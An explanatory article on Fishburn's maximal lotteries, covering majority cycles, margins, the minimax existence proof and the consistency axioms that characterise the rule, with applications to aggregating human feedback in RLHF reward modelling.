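# Maximal lotteries: Fishburn's randomised voting rule and its use in training AI on human feedback

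## What is a majority cycle, and why does it matter for training AI on human feedback?

A maximal lottery is a way for a group to choose by weighted random draw. Voters rank the options, and the rule gives each option a probability such that no other set of probabilities would, on average, win a majority comparison against it. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

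Since 2023, researchers have connected maximal lotteries to the training of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and people often disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes the general case for using voting theory, because someone has to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it, and voting theorists have long studied similar questions. One of their oldest findings is that majority preferences can contradict each other even when every voter's own preferences are consistent.

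### Majorities, margins and two ways to pick a winner

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 voters choose among four candidates. Each voter gives a ranking, which is a list of the candidates from best to worst without ties.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

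Candidate A has the most first places, with eight. But the other 13 voters all put A last, so counting first places alone throws away a lot of what the voters wrote down. Pairwise majority votes use more of it. For every pair of candidates, one counts how many voters put the first above the second. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An alternative that beats every other one in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who argued for pairwise voting in 1785. ("Alternative" is the general word for an option. It can be a candidate, a chatbot's response to a question or a whole model.)

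The margin M(x,y) measures how clear each of these contests is. It is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Here M(C,B) is 11/21 − 10/21, or about 0.05, while M(B,D) is 1 because every voter puts B above D. Margins run from −1 to 1, and swapping the two alternatives changes the sign. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other alternative.

The Borda rule, proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, elects B. With four candidates, it gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. B has seven first places, nine seconds and five thirds, which makes 44 points. C gets 38, A gets 24 and D gets 20.

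The pairwise votes give the same totals. B gets 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, which again makes 44. Borda proved in *On elections by ballot* that the two counts always agree. They agree because each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and also counts as one pairwise vote against each of those rivals. So the Borda rule ranks alternatives by their average success against the others. B wins 44 of the 63 votes in its three contests, about 70%, and C wins about 60%. The rule assumes that the steps between places are equal. Borda defended this assumption by pointing out that a ballot gives no reason to put the middle candidate nearer to the top one than to the bottom one.

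Condorcet thought that an alternative that beats every rival should win, however narrow the victories. Borda counted the size of every victory and defeat, so B's landslide over D outweighs its one-vote loss to C.

Condorcet gave a counterexample, which Barnett (2021) sets out in *The French Connection* along with translated passages from both men. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. Yet A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. B therefore wins on points whenever a first place is worth more than a second. Philosophers and economists still argue both sides.

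### When majorities run in a circle

Condorcet's principle has a gap, and he knew about it: there may be no Condorcet winner. Three voters are enough to show this.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. A majority therefore prefers z to x even though majorities prefer x to y and y to z. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Each margin around the cycle, M(x,y), M(y,z) and M(z,x), equals 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same example with three equal groups in place of three voters, so the cycle does not depend on there being only three voters.

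Each voter in the table has consistent preferences. Voter 1, for example, prefers x to y, y to z and x to z. The cycle appears only in the totals, because a different pair of voters makes up the majority in each comparison.

Now suppose the group has to name a fixed winner. If it names x, two of the three voters would rather have z. If it names z, two would rather have y, and if it names y, two would rather have x. Holding the votes one after another does not solve this problem. If the group first votes on x against y and then puts the winner up against z, x wins the first vote and z wins the second. If it starts with y against z, x wins overall, and if it starts with z against x, y does. The alternative left out of the first vote always wins, so the person who sets the agenda decides the result.

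The Borda rule doesn't pick a winner either, because each alternative gets three points. The example is symmetric, so no procedure that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike can favour one alternative over the others.

In Barnett's translation of Condorcet's own example of a cycle, 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Adding up the pairwise votes gives B 69 points, A 58 and C 53, so the Borda rule elects B, although 33 of the 60 voters would rather have A. A supporter of Borda can reply that B is the winner to whom the fewest voters would object, since 35 would object to A and 42 to C. That is a fair reason to choose B over the other two, but a majority still wants to replace B with A. Any fixed winner in a cycle like this has the same problem, because every alternative loses to some other one.

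### Lotteries

One solution is to allow the winner to be chosen at random. A lottery is a probability distribution over the alternatives, meaning that each one gets a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-voter cycle, the natural lottery gives x, y and z a probability of 1/3 each, which treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally. A fixed winner is the special case in which one alternative has probability 1.

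A lottery's probabilities can also describe shares of time or of a budget, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Suppose the lottery gives 1/2 to x and 1/4 each to y and z. If the three are candidates for a single post, one draw decides who gets the job. If they are restaurants and a group of coworkers draws every day, the group will eat at x about ten times in 20 working days. If they are projects sharing a $1 million fund, the money is divided without a draw, with $500,000 going to x and $250,000 to each of the other two.

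Probabilistic social choice is the study of rules that take in voters' preferences and return a lottery over the candidates. The most common such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and takes that voter's first choice. It is easy to run and gives every voter the same chance of deciding. But in the 21-voter election, it would give A the highest probability, 8/21 or about 38%, even though A loses to each of the other three candidates by 13 to 8. Allowing lotteries is therefore not enough, because a rule still has to choose among infinitely many of them.

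Brandl and colleagues note that cycles seem uncommon in political elections. The case for a rule that handles them depends partly on what the alternatives are and how people's opinions differ, and both look unusual when the alternatives are a language model's responses.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as follows.

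Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and, usually, from examples of good answers. They show annotators a prompt, which is a user's question or request, along with two possible responses, and each annotator marks the better one. Each annotator compares only a few pairs and never ranks all the responses, but from many annotators' choices developers can estimate the share of people who prefer response y to response y′. Subtracting the share who prefer y′ to y gives the margin M(y,y′), as in an election.

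Next, the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response to a prompt a single number. To get from comparisons to numbers they need an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers choose the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible.

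Last, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a KL penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference policy, normally the model they started with. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is exactly the reference probability multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the response's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

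A larger β magnifies differences in score. Suppose two responses start at 50% each and their scores differ by 0.2. The higher-scoring one rises to 55% with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and more than 99% with β = 30. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small error in the scores can therefore become a large one in the finished model.

This procedure cannot represent a majority cycle, because it gives each response a single score. If r(x) is above r(y) and r(y) is above r(z), then r(x) is above r(z), even if most annotators prefer z to x. If three equal groups of annotators hold the three rankings from the small cycle above, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the annotators agree on each one. With Condorcet's 60 voters as annotators and plenty of comparisons on every pair, B gets the top score, because fitted Bradley–Terry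 scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule. With a weak penalty, the trained model then gives response B almost every time, although 33 of the 60 annotators prefer A.

How serious this is depends on why annotators disagree. Halpern and colleagues observe that reward modelling treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one shared truth. That is reasonable for a question with a right answer, and Borda's rule can even work well there. Condorcet believed that when voters are trying to find the best option and sometimes make mistakes, an alternative that beats all the others is the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of which option is best. But if annotators disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, say on how to answer a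 question about religion or politics, there is no correct score for the reward model to recover, and the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule whether or not anyone intended it to.

A trained language model is already a lottery over responses, since it may well answer the same prompt differently each time. Its policy is the probability distribution over its responses to each prompt. A user who asks a question once gets a single draw from that distribution, and when thousands of people ask much the same question, the probabilities approximate the share of them who get each response. Developers who use many people's preferences to choose a policy are therefore choosing a lottery for each prompt, which is the problem that probabilistic social choice studies.

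However, ordinary RLHF does not choose those probabilities to settle disagreement. Suppose x, y and z are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. In the three-way cycle their scores are equal, so training leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model still answers x 80% of the time, even though the annotators' preferences are balanced among the three responses.

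## What is a maximal lottery, and what does it guarantee?

A maximal lottery takes its probabilities from the voters' margins alone. An election with 100 voters and three alternatives shows how.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, b, c |
| 35 | b, c, a |
| 25 | c, a, b |

Of the 100 voters, 65 prefer a to b, 75 prefer b to c, and 60 prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. The margins are M(a,b) = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, M(b,c) = 0.5 and M(c,a) = 0.2. The margin matrix M lists the margin of each row's alternative over each column's.

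| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| b | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each entry is minus the one on the opposite side of the diagonal. The mathematical term for this is skew-symmetric.

### The definition

Suppose p and q are two lotteries, and someone draws one alternative from each. On average, the margin of p's alternative over q's is

p^T M q = the sum of p(x) · M(x,y) · q(y) over all x and y

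where p(x) is the probability that p gives to x. (The left-hand side is matrix notation for the sum.) The lottery p is maximal if p^T M q ≥ 0 for every lottery q. No other lottery wins against it on average, just as no other alternative wins against a Condorcet winner.

There are infinitely many lotteries q, but it is enough to check the fixed alternatives. The result against a mixture is a weighted average of the results against its parts, so if no part wins against p, no mixture does either. With three alternatives this leaves three conditions:

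- against a: 0.2·p(c) − 0.3·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: 0.3·p(a) − 0.5·p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: 0.5·p(b) − 0.2·p(a) ≥ 0

If we multiply the first line by 0.5, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.3, and add them up, everything on the left cancels. Three numbers that are all at least zero and add up to zero must each be zero, so all three lines are equations. They give p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = 0.5 : 0.2 : 0.3. These numbers add up to 1, so the maximal lottery gives a 50%, b 20% and c 30%.

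Substituting the numbers confirms this, since the lottery's gains and losses are equal against each alternative. Against a, the lottery gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from c and loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from b. Against b, it gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from a and loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from c. Against c, it gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from b and loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from a.

The same steps work for any cycle of three alternatives. Each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

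p(a) = M(b,c) / (M(a,b) + M(b,c) + M(c,a))

and likewise for b, with M(c,a) on top, and for c, with M(a,b).

The lottery gives b less probability than c, even though more voters put b first, 35 against 25. This follows from the condition against a. A rival who proposes a beats b by 0.3 but loses to c by only 0.2, so the lottery needs three parts of c for every two parts of b to stop that rival from gaining. b is also the Borda winner, with 110 pairwise votes to a's 105 and c's 85, yet it gets the lowest probability of the three.

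### Why a maximal lottery always exists

The definition describes good play in a simple game. Two players each secretly write down an alternative. If the first writes x and the second writes y, the second pays the first M(x,y), and a negative amount means that the first pays the second. In the example, this is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. An opponent can beat a player who always writes a by always writing c, so a careful player chooses at random, with suitable probabilities. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) call this the margin game in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* and use it to compare AI agents, with tasks as the voters.

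The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every such game with finitely many options has a value, v. The first player has a mix that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second player has a mix that keeps the first player's average to at most v whatever the first does.

Brandt and Brandl (2022), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, show in a few lines that v is zero here:

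| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| v = max over p of min over q of p^T M q | what the first player can be sure of earning |
| = min over q of max over p of p^T M q | minimax theorem |
| = min over q of max over p of −(q^T M p) | skew-symmetry |
| = −(max over q of min over p of q^T M p) | moving the minus sign to the front swaps max and min |
| = −v | the bracket is the first line with p and q renamed |

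Only zero equals its own negative, so the first player has a mix p whose average result is at least zero against every q. By definition, p is a maximal lottery. The argument holds for any finite number of alternatives and any set of voters, whether or not there is a cycle. It uses only the margins, so it still holds if individual voters are inconsistent or have compared only some of the pairs. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities.

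### What voters can count on before and after the draw

A maximal lottery guarantees that a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the drawn alternative to any given rival as to prefer the rival. For example, the rival might be *b*, in a lottery that draws *a* with probability 0.5, *c* with probability 0.3 and *b* with probability 0.2. If 65% of voters prefer *a* to *b* and 25% prefer *c* to *b*, the chance that the voter prefers the draw is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 40%. The chance that the voter prefers *b* is also 40%, and in the remaining 20% of cases the draw is *b* itself.

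| Rival proposal | Voter prefers the draw | Voter prefers the rival | Draw and rival are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| b | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| c | 35% | 35% | 30% |

A maximal lottery has at least an even chance in this sense against every fixed alternative and every mixture. Other lotteries can lose to a fixed alternative. Random dictatorship would give a, b and c probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% here, and choosing a for certain beats that lottery by an average margin of 0.055. Choosing a for certain also beats a lottery with equal chances for all three, by about 0.033.

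"At least an even chance" can mean exactly an even chance. In the example, the maximal lottery ties with everything, including choosing option a for certain. The lottery still has an advantage over option a because nothing beats it, while c beats a.

A maximal lottery's guarantee holds only before the draw, when the objections to the alternatives are balanced against each other. In a cycle, a majority would prefer some other alternative to whichever one is drawn. If the draw gives a, for example, 60 of the 100 voters would rather have c.

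### How a voter compares two lotteries

Voters in this model rank alternatives, not lotteries, so their rankings have to be extended to lotteries. The extension used for maximal lotteries is that a voter prefers lottery p to lottery q if a draw from p is more likely to be better than a draw from q than the reverse. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, describes this in terms of regret, with the voter choosing the lottery that is less likely to turn out to be the wrong choice.

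This rule is a special case of a theory that Fishburn published in 1982, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Ordinary expected-utility theory gives every alternative a number u(x), and a person prefers the lottery with the higher average. Fishburn's theory gives a number φ(x,y) to every pair instead, for how strongly the person prefers x to y. Skew-symmetric means that φ(y,x) = −φ(x,y). Bilinear means that the number for two lotteries is the average over independent draws from them:

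φ(p,q) = the sum of p(x) · q(y) · φ(x,y) over all x and y

The person prefers p to q if φ(p,q) is positive. Expected utility is the case where φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q). The rule of preferring whichever lottery is more likely to give the better draw is the case where φ(x,y) is 1 if the person prefers x, −1 if they prefer y, and 0 if they prefer neither.

In that last case, averaging φ(x,y) over all voters gives the margin M(x,y), so p^T M q is the voters' average SSB utility for p over q. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, therefore call this way of comparing lotteries pairwise utilitarianism. They acknowledge that it is utilitarian only in a restricted sense, because it leaves out the strength of voters' preferences.

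That omission also matters for individual voters. Suppose someone ranks a first, b second and c third, and compares an even split between a and c with a lottery of two-thirds b and one-third c. A draw from the first lottery is better than a draw from the second half of the time and worse a third of the time, so the rule picks the first. But if they like b almost as much as a and dread c, the second is the sensible choice because it has the lower chance of c. The effect on overall welfare can be large.

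Another oddity is that one person's preferences between lotteries can run in a circle. Brandl and Brandt give an example with someone who ranks a, b, c, d:

- c for certain is better than a lottery of 2/5 a and 3/5 d in 60% of draws, and worse in 40%.
- That lottery is better than a lottery of 3/5 b and 2/5 d in 40% of draws, and worse in 36%.
- The lottery of 3/5 b and 2/5 d is better than c in 60% of draws, and worse in 40%.

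Brandl and Brandt do not think this is a defect. They cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence of people choosing this way. They also argue that a best choice can exist even when preferences contain cycles, as long as small changes to a lottery don't reverse a strict preference and mixing lotteries preserves preferences, so that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of them is better too.

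A familiar objection is the money pump, in which someone who prefers c to a, b to c and a to b might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Brandl and Brandt answer that a person who can choose any mixture of the three would take the best one and turn down every further swap. This also works for a group before it draws from the lottery, but if it draws a, a majority would again pay to exchange it for c.

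The guarantee covers the average number of voters who prefer each result, but not the number who would vote for each lottery. Suppose that, before the draw, the 100 voters hold a ballot on whether to use the maximal lottery or choose c. The 25 voters who rank c first vote for c, since the draw can't give them anything better. The 35 who rank b, c, a also vote for c, because the draw is worse than c for them 50% of the time and better only 20% of the time. The lottery therefore loses the ballot by 60 to 40. It breaks even in the earlier table because the draw is better than c 70% of the time for the 40 voters who rank c last. Brandt notes that when there is no Condorcet winner, any lottery can be overturned by some majority in a ballot of this kind.

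### When the result is certain, and when it is unique

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1. Any lottery that gives some probability to other alternatives would lose to the Condorcet winner on average, because it ties when it draws the winner and loses when it draws anything else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example with 21 voters, C is therefore certain to win, even though it beats B by a single vote. With only two alternatives, the rule is simple majority voting, so an alternative preferred by 51% of voters always wins.

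Choosing one alternative with certainty can also be maximal if that alternative ties with some rivals and beats the rest. In a true cycle, every maximal lottery randomises. Lanctot and colleagues call the alternatives with positive probability the Condorcet winners, which is wrong in a cycle because there are none.

A change of mind by just two voters can turn a random result into a certain one. Suppose that some of the 35 voters who rank b, c, a now put a above c. After nine have done so, c still beats a by 51 to 49, and the maximal lottery is about 61% a, 2% b and 37% c. After two more do so, a beats c by 51 to 49 and wins for certain.

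After exactly ten changes, a and c tie, and there are many maximal lotteries. All of them give b zero probability and a at least 62.5%, with the rest going to c. If the electorate is two voters with opposite rankings, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal.

There is rarely more than one maximal lottery. When an odd number of voters rank the alternatives without ties, there is exactly one, and it gives positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. With an even number of voters, several maximal lotteries are possible, but Brandl and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters holding each ranking can leave only one.

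A cycle can involve only some of the alternatives. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that alternative. In the 100-voter example, it contains all three. If a fourth alternative d lost to each of a, b and c by 51 to 49, it would be outside the Smith set, and the maximal lottery would give it zero probability.

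A maximal lottery never draws an alternative from outside the Smith set. If a lottery sometimes draws outsiders and sometimes members, it loses overall to a second lottery that works the same way but draws again whenever it gets an outsider. The two are even on average when the first lottery draws a member, and the first loses when it draws an outsider, because every member beats every outsider. A lottery that draws only outsiders loses to any member, so it can't be maximal either.

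The support can be smaller than the Smith set. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. D loses to both A and C by 90 to 10 but beats B by 55 to 45, and this win puts it in the Smith set. The maximal lottery gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B, 2/3 to C and nothing to D. The delegates can split the budget among the proposals in these proportions. Health, for example, gets 20%, 40% and 30% of the money under A, B and C, so it gets 30% overall.

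### Kreweras, Fishburn and the rediscoveries

Kreweras published the idea of a randomised Condorcet winner in 1965. Four years later, Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* that refusing to consider lotteries can lead to outcomes that many people find unfair. In his example, two parties agree on an even lottery between Smith and Jones for mayor because Brown would otherwise win. But Zeckhauser had voters choose between lotteries by ordinary majority, as in the ballot on c above, and such votes can produce cycles. According to Brandl and colleagues, replacing that majority with the expected majority removes this problem and leads directly to maximal lotteries.

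Fishburn developed the rule in detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). He justified it with axioms about a group's preferences between lotteries. He also showed that it always selects a majority alternative when one exists, and never selects an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers to it.

Others found the same solution without knowing of this work, and Brandt and Brandl list the names it acquired. The political scientists Felsenthal and Machover called the rule the game theory procedure in 1992. In 1993, the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied its support as the bipartisan set, a name suggested by their fellow economist Roger Myerson. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen called the rule the game theory method in 2010. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to machine learning in 2015 as the von Neumann winner, while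 working on duelling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm tries two options at a time and learns only which did better. Annotators give similar feedback when they compare two responses.

### Margins or only their signs

These works do not all use the same matrix. Kreweras counted only who wins each comparison, which amounts to replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative one with −1. The bipartisan set and the game theory procedure do the same. Rivest and Shen used the margins themselves, and Fishburn allowed both, along with many versions in between.

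In the 100-voter example, the version with signs treats all three victories alike, so a, b and c each get 1/3. The version with margins gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. Another of Fishburn's versions cubes each margin, which gives large majorities even more influence. The probabilities are then proportional to 0.125, 0.008 and 0.027, or about 78%, 5% and 17%.

Signs and margins can even lead to lotteries with no alternative in common, as Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show with an election in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. The version with signs has the practical advantage of requiring only the winner of each comparison, not the margin. But ignoring the margins can leave every voter worse off. In another election, with five voters and nine alternatives, the version with signs gives each alternative 1/9. Moving the probability of three of the alternatives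 to three others would improve the lottery for all five voters, however strong their preferences. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that the version with margins is the only one in Fishburn's family that never selects a lottery that can be improved in this way.

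## Which consistency axioms single out maximal lotteries?

The case for margins over signs favours one member of Fishburn's family over another, but a group still needs a reason to use the family at all. Social choice theorists usually argue for a voting rule by stating axioms, conditions that a rule should meet in every election, and proving that only one rule meets them all. The best-known result of this kind for maximal lotteries uses two axioms, one about merging electorates and one about adding copies of an alternative.

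### Merging electorates

Suppose two towns vote separately on the same alternatives and choose the same lottery. Population-consistency requires that they also choose it when they pool their votes.

The first town has the 100 voters from the earlier example, whose maximal lottery is 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. The second town has 200 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 90 | a, b, c |
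| 35 | b, c, a |
| 25 | c, a, b |
| 50 | c, b, a |

Here a beats b by 0.15, b beats c by 0.25, and c beats a by 0.1. Each margin is half as large as in the first town, but the lottery is the same because the probabilities depend only on the ratios between the margins. Among all 300 voters the margins are 0.2, about 0.33 and about 0.13, which have the same ratios and so give the same lottery.

The towns' margins need not be proportional for this to work. Suppose p is maximal in two electorates with margin matrices M′ and M″, and the first contains a share λ of all the voters. The margins of the merged electorate are the weighted average of the two, so for every rival lottery q

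p^T (λM′ + (1−λ)M″) q = λ · p^T M′ q + (1−λ) · p^T M″ q

Both terms on the right are at least zero because p is maximal in each electorate. Their sum is also at least zero, so p is maximal in the merged electorate.

If a rule violates this axiom, whoever divides the voters into districts can influence the result, which Brandl and colleagues give as one reason to want the axiom. The version of maximal lotteries that uses only the signs of the margins violates it. In the first town, this version gives a, b and c a probability of one third each. Suppose the cycle runs the other way in another town of 100 voters, where b beats a by 0.4, c beats b by 0.2, and a beats c by 0.1. The probabilities there are also one third each. But when the two towns merge, b beats a by 0.05 and c by 0.15, so b wins with certainty. Slides on the joint work of Brandl and Brandt list several rules in public use that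 also violate the axiom, including instant-runoff voting and the Schulze method, which the software project Debian uses.

### Adding copies of an alternative

Clones are alternatives that are adjacent in every voter's ranking. Each voter therefore ranks any other alternative either above all the clones or below all of them, so the clones have the same margin against it. Cloning-consistency, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, requires that adding clones of one alternative does not change the other alternatives' probabilities.

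The Borda rule violates it. In the 100-voter example, b wins with 110 pairwise votes to a's 105. Suppose we add an alternative a′ that every voter ranks directly below a. Against a′, a gains 100 votes and b gains only 35, so a now wins by 205 to 145, although no voter has changed their mind about a, b or c. Anyone who wants a to win can therefore nominate a slightly worse copy of it.

Composition-consistency, a stronger axiom that Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced in 1996, also determines how the clones divide their probability. Each clone's probability must equal the probability the rule gives the group when a single clone stands in for it, multiplied by the clone's own probability when the rule is applied to the clones alone.

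In the example, b has a probability of 20%. Suppose b is a proposal to build a park, and its supporters replace it with two versions, b₁ and b₂. If 60 of the 100 voters prefer b₁ to b₂, b₁ gets the full 20% and b₂ gets nothing, because a maximal lottery between two options selects the majority winner. If the supporters instead replace b with three versions that beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each version gets a third of the 20%.

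| Alternatives | a | c | Versions of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of b | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Two versions, with 60 voters preferring b₁ | 50% | 30% | 20% and 0% |
| Three versions in an even cycle | 50% | 30% | 6.7% each |

Giving b₁ 12% and b₂ 8%, in line with the 60–40 vote, would not produce a maximal lottery, because choosing b₁ for certain would beat it. That choice would do exactly as well against a and c as before, and would also gain 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 on average from the times when the lottery draws b₂.

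This separation holds in general. The expected margin of one lottery over another is the sum of two parts. The first comes from comparisons in which at least one alternative lies outside the group of clones, and it depends on the clones' probabilities only through their total. The second comes from comparisons between clones. If a lottery is maximal at both levels, both parts are at least zero, so it is maximal overall.

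Random dictatorship satisfies the weaker axiom. The 35 voters who put b first will put one of its versions first, so the versions get 35% between them however many there are. But it fails the stronger axiom, composition-consistency. Suppose all 35 of those voters prefer b₁ to b₂, while 40 of the other 65 prefer b₂. Random dictatorship then gives b₁ 35% and b₂ nothing. In a contest between b₁ and b₂ alone, it would give them 60% and 40%, so composition-consistency requires dividing the 35% into 21% for b₁ and 14% for b₂.

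### Copies that are not quite clones

If even one voter ranks another alternative between two versions, the versions are no longer clones, and the axioms no longer guarantee that adding a version leaves the other alternatives' probabilities unchanged. In a close election the change can be large.

Suppose 101 of 200 voters prefer a to b, so the margin is 0.01 and a wins for certain. Then someone adds a near-copy of a, called a′.

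| Number of voters | Where they rank the two versions |
|---|---|
| 99 | both above b |
| 99 | both below b |
| 2 | a above b, and a′ below b |

Suppose also that 101 of the 200 voters prefer a′ to a. Then a beats b, b beats a′, and a′ beats a, each by 0.01. Because the margins in this cycle are equal, each alternative gets a probability of one third. Adding the near-copy a′ has raised b from 0% to 33%, even though only two voters rank b between a and a′. If those two voters moved a′ above b, a′ would beat both a and b and win with certainty.

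The result is more extreme when voters care about the difference between the versions. In a cycle of three, b's probability is proportional to the margin between a and a′. If 130 of the 200 voters prefer a′ to a, that margin is 0.3, and b gets 0.3 / 0.32, or about 94%.

This can happen only if the vote between b and at least one of the versions is close. A voter who ranks b between a and a′ counts as +1 in one version's margin over b and −1 in the other's, so the two margins differ by at most twice the share of such voters. If 5% of voters rank b between the versions and a beats b by more than 0.1, then a′ also beats b, and b still gets zero probability. In the 200-voter example, the change matters little in terms of majority support, because only 101 voters prefer a to b. But if a and a′ are two wordings of a helpful answer and b is a refusal, the model goes from never refusing to refusing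 a third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to give the same answer in many paraphrases, orders and lengths, and that the number of these near-copies among the candidate responses is often arbitrary. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but near-copies are harder to handle, and fitted reward models are sensitive to them as well.

### Why only a lottery can satisfy both axioms

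Most voting rules name a winner, or several tied winners, without assigning probabilities. Brandl and colleagues prove that no such rule satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does.

The characterisation also assumes a few background conditions. With one voter and two alternatives, the rule must elect the one the voter prefers. If it accepts two lotteries, it must accept any mixture of them. Its results must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with the voters' preferences. It must also be decisive, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the shares of voters holding each ranking can always leave a single lottery. Rules that name winners are a special case, treated as accepting every lottery over the tied winners.

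The impossibility goes back to the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is characteristic of the Borda rule and other rules that add up points for places in a ranking, while the rules known to handle clones well tend to elect Condorcet winners. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that a rule without lotteries can't elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and also satisfy population-consistency, a conflict that can be shown with eleven voters.

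| Group | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First group, 6 voters | two each for a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c |
| Second group, 5 voters | three for a, b, c; two for b, a, c |

The first group's preferences form a symmetric cycle, so a rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike has to declare a three-way tie. In the second group, a is the Condorcet winner. Since a is among the winners in both groups, population-consistency requires it to be among the winners in the merged electorate too. But among all 11 voters, b beats a by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4, so Condorcet's principle requires b to be the only winner.

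Lotteries remove this conflict because they describe the first group's result more precisely. A three-way tie would make electing a for certain acceptable, but the group's only maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of exactly one third. The two groups therefore have no maximal lottery in common, so population-consistency places no constraint on the merged electorate.

To prove the impossibility, Brandl and colleagues construct six elections with three alternatives in which the axioms force any rule without lotteries to include both a and b among the winners. In one of them, half the voters rank a, b, c and the other half rank b, c, a. Here b and c are clones, everyone prefers b to c, and a ties with b. By population-consistency, a and b must also both win in every mixture of these elections. The shares of voters holding each of the six possible rankings sum to one, so the possible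 elections form a five-dimensional space, and the mixtures fill a solid region of it. Both a and b win throughout that region, which contradicts decisiveness.

The proof that only maximal lotteries remain starts with two alternatives, where population-consistency alone allows infinitely many rules. These include majority voting, which gives all the probability to the alternative with more votes, random dictatorship, which gives each alternative a probability equal to its share of the votes, and rules in between. If a rule allows some mixture of x and y when x has a majority, composition-consistency, applied with a third alternative, forces it to allow all mixtures of the two. By symmetry, it must do the same when y has an equally large majority, and by population-consistency, in every election with a margin between these two. Decisiveness rules this out, so only majority voting is left.

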